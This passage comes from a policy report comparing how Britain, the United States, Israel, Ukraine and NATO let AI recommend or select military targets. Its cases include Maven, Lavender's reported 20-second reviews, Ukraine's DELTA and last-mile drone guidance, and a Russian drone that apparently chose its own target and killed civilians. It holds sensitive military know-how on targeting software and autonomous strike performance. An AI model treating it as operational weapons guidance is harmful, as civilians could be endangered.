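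Another memo, signed on 28 September, speeds up the Pentagon's approvals without abolishing them. It covers counter-drone weapons, many of which probably fall under the directive's exemptions for defence. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. That is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but it makes refusing a weapon more work than approving one. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations. The Pentagon had issued a "corrected copy" by 10 November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

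Congress could write some limits into law, which Hegseth could not change by memo. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for safeguards in the 2027 defence bill.

### A target's path through Maven

Much of the American military's AI doesn't fire weapons, so it doesn't go through the senior review. The best-known example is Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

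Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher beside a warehouse. Maven's algorithms mark it on a digital map, along with other possible targets. An analyst opens the image and confirms or rejects the label. If she confirms it, staff add other intelligence, check for protected sites nearby and propose the launcher as a target. The software can then suggest which aircraft or guns could hit it. An officer with the necessary authority approves the strike, and the order goes to the unit that will carry it out.

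Maven therefore analyses and recommends, while people keep the formal power to approve, but far fewer people are now involved. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

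Katrina Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported a soldier's estimate that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. It also reported that people correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Those scores are more than two years old and the models have since changed, but the scores show why the analyst's check mattered. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to the head of the intelligence agency that then ran much of it.

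The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and it doesn't name Maven. The boundary is awkward because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks those the operator has selected. The directive's rules on testing and screens apply if that software is part of a missile launcher, but the Pentagon can treat the same software as an ordinary information system if it runs on a laptop in a headquarters and sends its results to the launcher's crew. Neither arrangement needs senior review as long as an operator selects the targets.

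CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. This approach would bring Maven under the directive, and it makes sense if the danger lies in how the parts work together. Reviewers would also have to examine a network that changes every time someone connects a new sensor, so they would need to approve a range of configurations in advance.

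Without that change, weaker rules govern targeting software. The law of war applies to every strike, and commanders must follow their rules of engagement. The Pentagon also set out six tenets for responsible AI in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who led a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said the tenets were not rules, though officials understood them to be important.

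KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO questioned one official from each of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, not knowing whether anyone will monitor a target-recognition tool is a gap, and Directive 3000.09 would require a team to close it in an autonomous weapon.

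President Trump also withdrew the previous administration's policy on AI in national security and ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement could eventually set firmer rules for systems like Maven.

### The school in Minab

American forces used both Maven and Claude in the 2026 war in Iran, but it is much less clear what role, if any, either played in the strike on the girls' school in Minab.

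The Americans may have relied on an outdated record of a naval compound, and some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, but neither point shows that AI chose the school. A person might have taken the school from an old target list, or software might have moved an old record up the list because it matched a known naval site. AI might also have done nothing to this record but produced so many other targets that nobody had time to recheck it.

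Investigators could use logs to distinguish between these explanations. The logs should show who or what proposed the target, how old the record was, which warnings appeared and how long the approving officer spent reviewing the target.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said during the campaign that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. That probably describes the formal arrangement accurately. But if an officer approved the school as a target because the screen still showed a naval building, she made the final decision without knowing the most important fact, that the building was a school. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn made the general point that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

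The senior review under Directive 3000.09 would not have prevented this. A missile that flies to coordinates a person chose is semi-autonomous at most, so it doesn't need the review. The review would not have checked the age of a database record anyway. The people most likely to catch the error were those who maintained the target list and those who looked for signs of civilians.

The Pentagon has weakened part of that second group. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's programme for reducing civilian harm in May and found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a data platform had ended, and a senior committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to strikes on civilians. Without the staff and the data,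 the military would find it difficult to learn from Minab even if it wanted to.

### Two triggers for a review

The American and British systems react to different things.

| Question | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What brings in the most senior reviewers? | The weapon can select and engage targets by itself, and no exemption applies | The team rates the remaining risk as severe or critical |
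| Who approves? | Three named officials, at two stages | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Does the rulebook cover targeting software that only advises? | Only if it is part of a weapon system | Yes |
| How can a team depart from the procedure? | A waiver from the Deputy Secretary | Tailoring of individual requirements |
| When was the latest revision or review due? | September 2026, then every year | November 2026, then at least every two years |

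Senior review of the veto version of the artillery tool is harder to avoid in the United States than in Britain. Even if a team adds a boundary, a stop button and a better camera, the tool can still select and engage targets, so the three American officials must review it. In Britain, the same safeguards could lower both the risk rating and the level of approval required.

The British approach is better for the version that only recommends. If the officer has too little time to check the tool's advice, a British team can rate the risk as severe and refer it to the top of the department. The American senior review never applies to this version, however little time the officer has. British legal reviews would also cover the tool, while American ones might not.

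The MOD could keep its risk ratings for all AI and add a minimum rating for any weapon that can fire without a person's approval, exempting defences like Phalanx.

The United States publishes more of its procedure for approving weapons than the UK does. Anyone can read who signs, what they must verify and how the exemptions work, and the published material includes a flow chart. Part 2 of the UK's JSP 936 is not available to outsiders. Neither country regularly discloses which weapons it has approved or refused.

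### What the partnership could carry across

These differences will matter more if the two countries build systems together. The partnership they announced in September 2026 joins Taskforce RAID to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes the partnership's focus as trusted, interoperable systems that can protect critical infrastructure and work across areas such as sea lanes and airspace. The announcement doesn't mention a shared approval process, so any account of how American practice might spread is an inference.

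Directive 3000.09 makes RAID's American partner responsible for guidance on testing AI in autonomous weapons, so it already has a standard to offer. Using American test results could save the MOD months, but it would be risky if, for example, the Americans had tested a drone-detection model over a desert and the Royal Navy wanted it for the North Sea. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells American organisations to reuse one another's approvals when they face the same threat. A British team in a hurry might want to do the same, but JSP 936 would still require it to show that the system worked in British conditions.

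Contracts could also bring American practice to Britain. President Trump's memorandum requires the US government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system its forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. A joint system might include that protection, but under the memorandum only the US government can give approval. Britain would need its own clause to stop a supplier, or the US government, from changing a model that British sailors were using.

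American AI can influence British military decisions most directly by supplying a target. Suppose American software identifies a suspicious boat near an undersea cable and sends its position to a British ship with the label "hostile". The software may have needed no senior review in the United States, because it only gives advice. On the ship, that advice could be the main reason for an attack. The captain could not easily check it if the ship received the label without the evidence behind it.

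## How Israel, Ukraine and NATO delegate decisions to AI

The Pentagon publishes its rules on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can at least compare American practice with them. Israel, Ukraine and NATO have published much less. Most of what outsiders know about Israeli targeting software comes from anonymous officers. The evidence on Ukraine comes from official claims, visitors' observations and wreckage, and the best recent evidence on NATO comes from a single wargame.

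### Lavender and the 20-second review

Lavender is a program that reportedly picked out people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, after interviewing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The Guardian had access to the same testimony, so its story is not independent confirmation.

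According to the officers, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data on Gaza's population for people with similar traits. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, and so could changing phones or addresses often. All of these can have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when people flee their homes and borrow phones.

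At its peak, the list reportedly had 37,000 names. Its length depended on the minimum score the army set for inclusion. Lowering that score produced more targets, including people with weaker links to an armed group.

Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and reportedly found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 people. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

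The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a policeman whose phone records looked like a militant's, so it would have missed most of the errors that mattered.

Another program, The Gospel, reportedly proposed buildings as targets, and a third, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a flagged man went home. But people decided how many civilians they were prepared to kill. The officers said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Under that policy, those civilians would have been killed even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly.

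The Israeli army rejects this account. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the army told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The army also said its analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database that cross-references sources could also produce a score. The main dispute is over how officers used the result. Logs of what evidence an officer opened, and for how long, could largely settle this, but the army has not released any. Six people with direct experience are a serious source, but no outsider has been able to test what they said. War on the Rocks notes that Amnesty International and an independent UN commission have accused Israel of knowingly causing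 thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the reported use of Lavender. Israel denies this too.

Even in the officers' account, Lavender only made recommendations. If they are right, the army gave the software very little formal authority but let it largely determine who was on the list of people to kill.

### How a target moves through DELTA

Ukrainian units share targets through DELTA, a network that soldiers can open in a web browser or on a phone. James Andreasen, an American Apache instructor who spent six months with the US group assisting Ukraine, described it for West Point's Modern War Institute.

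In his example, an operator has 30 live drone feeds on screen, chosen from a much larger number. AI software called Avengers flashes an alert beside one that seems to show a vehicle. A person looks at the picture and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps as a "howitzer" or "unknown", then publishes it on DELTA's map. The local commander, who already has authority to attack in that area, can order any available crew to strike.

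Avengers therefore searches the video first, and people do the rest of the work. Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each one. The other 30 per cent get no alert, so someone has to notice them unaided. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how often Avengers mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle. The MOD is giving British companies access to data from the same source for its drone-swarm competition.

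Units can then use a module called Target Hub to match a target with a weapon. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* describes it as a way to create, share, prioritise and assign targets. The module also shows which targets another unit is already handling, so that two brigades don't fire at the same one.

Ukraine's 8th Corps, which tested Target Hub in combat for two months, compared it to a taxi app. A scout reports a target, DELTA lists the friendly units that could hit it, and someone sends a command to one of them. The corps said approval sometimes took three days when reports had to go up the chain of command, and now takes minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*. On this description, Target Hub at most recommends a unit, and people still choose.

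Much of the time saved seems to come from giving authority to more junior people rather than to software. A three-day wait for a senior officer's decision disappears once a local commander can make it. Andreasen draws a similar lesson, which he calls "organizational", from an exercise in Germany where a platoon-sized group of Ukrainians stopped an American armoured brigade. The British Army might therefore gain some of the speed it wants from ASGARD by changing who can approve a strike, without delegating more to the software.

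DELTA also makes it easier to question a label. Each object on the map can keep its picture, time, source and history, along with the username of the person who reported it. A drone crew can message that person to ask whether a vehicle has moved. The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado in 2003 had no comparable way to question the symbol on their screen.

POST cites a Ukrainian government claim that DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. By July 2026, DELTA was recording more than 6,600 targets hit each day, according to the ministry's figures in UA.NEWS's *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). Both figures come from the government, and they may not count the same things. Neither shows how many of the targets were first found by software, or how many were mistakes.

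### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Both Ukraine and Russia have responded with last-mile guidance, in which the pilot finds a target and locks the software on to it. The software then tracks the target through the drone's camera and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

This is action on approval, because a person has chosen the particular vehicle. But once the link is lost, the pilot can't withdraw that approval. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), which summarises a CSIS report, says the range at which software can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and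 two kilometres in 72. If pilots lock on from further away, a civilian car has more time to pull up beside the target when nobody can call off the attack.

CSIS found that this kind of guidance raised the hit rates of small first-person-view drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. With it, Ukrainian units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But Andreasen reports that experienced pilots frequently prefer to fly the last stretch by hand because they hit more often that way. The software may help most when the pilot is inexperienced or the link is poor, which would explain both findings. A skilled pilot can also notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object.

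In September, Ukraine's defence ministry tested AI-guided drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.

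Three attempts are a weak test of reliability, since a drone that hit only half the time would still have a 50 per cent chance of passing. The published conditions also don't mention any civilian vehicles that the drone had to avoid. A country that urgently needs drones may reasonably accept a quick test, but this one didn't measure whether the drones could avoid hitting the wrong vehicle.

The ministry said that hits using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year and that "the decision to use it is made by a human". This could mean that a person chooses each target, or only that a person chooses to switch on the guidance. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) supports the second reading, since it reports that soldiers will decide when to use the function on particular missions. In practice, the pilot normally chooses both the target and whether to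 use the guidance.

### What Ukraine's rules require

Ukraine's official position is hard to establish. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons that use AI. Perhaps the ministry has internal rules but no general policy, or its rules cover only some weapons.

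The most detailed public guidance is *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* (2026), a booklet for Ukrainian forces published by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call. It requires meaningful human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack when forces use autonomous systems. Under the guidelines, forces must not use such systems in densely populated areas except for imperative military necessity. A system that loses its link should return to base, shut down or make itself safe.

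Under its launch checklist, two independent sources should confirm the target where feasible, and the operator should keep the final decision. A superior commander can authorise a launch even if some points on the list are unconfirmed. The booklet is guidance for soldiers and does not have the force of an order.

The booklet defines an autonomous system as one that selects its own target, so its rule about losing the link may not apply to a last-mile drone, whose pilot has already chosen the target. But the checklist for all uncrewed systems also tells crews to identify the target again during the attack and stop if they have any doubt, which a pilot can't do once the screen goes blank.

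One drone engineer claims that Ukraine has gone further. Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that about two years ago ten quadcopters with no connection to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut. People who later flew drones over the area reportedly found that two soldiers and a truck had been hit. UNITED24 Media calls his statements the only evidence of the attack. CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield, while Andreasen describes them as "uncommon". Kokhanovskyy's account alone does not establish that the attack took place, but Ukraine may have run trials that outside researchers did not see.

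Ukrainian officials also describe the goal in different ways. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, said in the Associated Press's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (2026) that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes full drone autonomy as Ukraine's ultimate objective. In a submission to the UN, Ukraine listed fully autonomous weapons and the loss of human control among the main risks of military AI. Britain has an interest in which view prevails because the MOD helps fund Tsvok's centre.

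### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

The New York Times reported on 24 August that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and its software had then chosen what to hit. The target was most likely propane tanks, which the drone's makers had trained it to recognise. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

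The newspaper's sources were Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone specialists and investigators who had examined the wreckage. They gave several reasons to think nobody had been flying the drones. The drones sent no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two of them contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software. The data was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying what to attack. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that Nvidia identified its product from the newspaper's photographs.

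The missing antennas are good evidence that no pilot guided the drone at the end, but a drone without a pilot could also fly to a fixed point on a map. The code is better evidence that software selected the target. However, Ukrainian officials and specialists described the code, and Nvidia confirmed only the hardware. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and many other outlets relayed the same investigation.

People chose the petrol station, loaded a category of target and launched the drone, so War on the Rocks goes too far in describing it as a weapon with "no human involvement". On the five-step scale, the drone acted within set limits. British policy accepts human control through limits set in advance, so a similar British drone would not breach it merely by having no pilot. A British team would still have to show that it could use the drone lawfully, which would be very difficult beside an apartment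 building.

According to The Insider, the drone crashed because it failed to get round a building on its way to the propane tanks. The deaths therefore also don't appear to have resulted from software mistaking people for the tanks. Human approval of the target might not have prevented the crash, but a pilot with a live picture might have steered away. Approving a target and controlling a flight thus protect people against different failures.

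### NATO's Maven and its agents

NATO's version of Palantir's Maven Smart System began initial operations in 2026. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, can now use it. In November, NATO connected AI agents to Maven for Winter Storm 2030, a wargame in Britain in which Russia threatens the alliance in the High North, according to Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression*.

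One agent recommended that an AWACS radar aircraft stay away from a Russian bomber, not approach a Russian destroyer, and move higher and further back, under the protection of a British Type 45 destroyer. A commander would still have had to give the order. To judge the advice, the commander would need to know where the bomber was, how recent that information was, and how far the Type 45 could protect the aircraft. They would also have to decide how much radar coverage to give up for safety.

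Engineers worked overnight to automate more of the staff's work. Their process used AI to read one order, generate further orders from it, test them in simulations and begin turning the results into tasks for troops. Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said proudly that this "didn't exist yesterday". That speed is impressive in an experiment, but staff in a real headquarters would need time to test the process, because a mistake in the first order could spread to every order based on it.

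Captain Justin Cobb, a senior staff officer, asked the software to write a warning order, which tells units to prepare for an operation. He gave it a detailed prompt, and it produced six pages in 45 seconds. Cobb estimated that it had saved him two days on formatting and language alone. Checking the draft at ten minutes a page would take about an hour and still save most of that time. Skipping the check because the draft was well written would save the hour too, but could let an error through.

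Cobb described the software as a tool for experts, not a replacement for them, and said it should free people to think. The evidence is participants' impressions during an experiment, not a measured comparison of AI plans with human ones. NATO has published general principles for responsible AI but does not appear to have published a procedure specifying which agent outputs a person must approve before Maven passes them on.

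### British officers on a shared network

NATO plans to connect its Maven to versions that member states own, which David calls "peering". He said Britain is one of the countries with the same platform. British officers already work in NATO headquarters, including the British-led Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, so they may soon have to act on recommendations from software that the MOD did not buy or test.

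Suppose an AI agent drafts an order for a British artillery battery to fire on a Russian radar, and a British major in a NATO headquarters has ten minutes to approve it. The agent chose the battery, and an American analyst confirmed the radar's position an hour ago. British service law applies to the major even though she works for NATO. Britain also has a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target before its battery fires.

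It is much less clear how JSP 936 would apply. NATO, not the MOD, acquired the software, so a British team may never have given it a risk rating. Even if one did, NATO engineers could have changed the agent since. Before relying on the system, the MOD could ask NATO for its test results, notice of every significant change and the right to test the agent with British data.

Allies can normally refuse to let their own forces carry out an attack that their law forbids. That only helps the major if she can see why the agent recommended the attack. A DELTA-style record would give her the original image, its age and the analyst's name to check. If peering sends her only a symbol and an order, she is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

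Allies can also act on British analysis shared over the network. A British analyst might label a vehicle as hostile for her own commander to investigate, while an allied headquarters with different rules treats the label as enough to justify an attack. Her label would then have served as the human check for a strike she knew nothing about. Labels on a shared network should therefore specify what the person confirmed, such as "this is a lorry" or "this lorry belongs to the enemy".

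### Five practices compared

The table leaves out automatic defences such as Phalanx and Patriot. It covers other kinds of attack, as well as the planning behind them.

| | Highest degree documented | Who authorises it | Human act required | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Acts on approval (ASGARD prototype) | The level that approves a system depends on its risk rating; a commander approves the strike | Context-appropriate involvement, which can mean setting limits in advance | JSP 936 Part 1, but no ASGARD error rates or list of approved systems |
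| US | Acts on approval (semi-autonomous weapons); Maven recommends | An officer approves the strike; three senior officials review most autonomous weapons | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive 3000.09, but no regular list of approved weapons |
| Israel | Recommends (Lavender, as reported; the army denies it) | An officer approves the target | Independent examination, according to the army; about 20 seconds, according to the officers | Statements to the press, but apparently no comparable rulebook |
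| Ukraine | Acts on approval, even after the link fails; one unconfirmed report of attacks within set limits | A local commander with delegated authority | Choosing the target and locking on to it | Test conditions, ministry claims and recommended guidelines |
| NATO | Recommends and drafts orders (Maven agents in a wargame) | A commander | Giving the order | General principles, but apparently no approval procedure for agents |

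Several British safeguards have no obvious counterpart in what the other four have published. Under JSP 936, even software that only gives advice can be referred to the top of the department because of its risk rating. Each major MOD organisation has a named officer responsible for its AI assurance, and must report on that assurance every year. Britain's legal reviews of weapons also cover software that processes target data. The American reviews are narrower, and Israel has not joined the treaty whose Article 36 requires such reviews. If Britain had developed Lavender, all these rules should have applied to it, though the MOD might still have rated its risk too low.

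Britain also lacks some safeguards that other countries have. It has no equivalent of the American rule that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons, whatever safeguards those weapons have. The guidelines for Ukrainian forces call for control over both the target and the moment of attack, and for two sources where feasible. These guidelines are much clearer than Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", although nobody has shown how often Ukrainian units follow them. Ukraine also published the pass mark for its September drone tests, while the MOD does not appear to have published any results from its AI Model Arena.

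A treaty could set a common minimum, and one of the clearest options is to require a person to verify targets selected by AI. But the United States and Russia got negotiators to remove that requirement from a UN draft, according to a Washington Post report relayed by UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026).

Some comparisons between the five are unfair. Ukraine is fighting for survival, and The Cipher Brief reports that its frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. One brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. A rule that made every drone turn back when it lost its link could lead Ukraine to lose ground and soldiers. Britain can test its systems for longer because the people testing them are not currently under fire.

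The target also matters more than the degree of delegation. A Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a tank in an empty field is delegated more than Lavender reportedly was, but it endangers far fewer civilians than a recommendation to bomb a family home. The public evidence on ASGARD comes from exercises, while there are accounts of what Israeli and Ukrainian forces did in war. British rules look stricter than the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described, but no one has published how long a British officer spends on each target when there are 240 a day.
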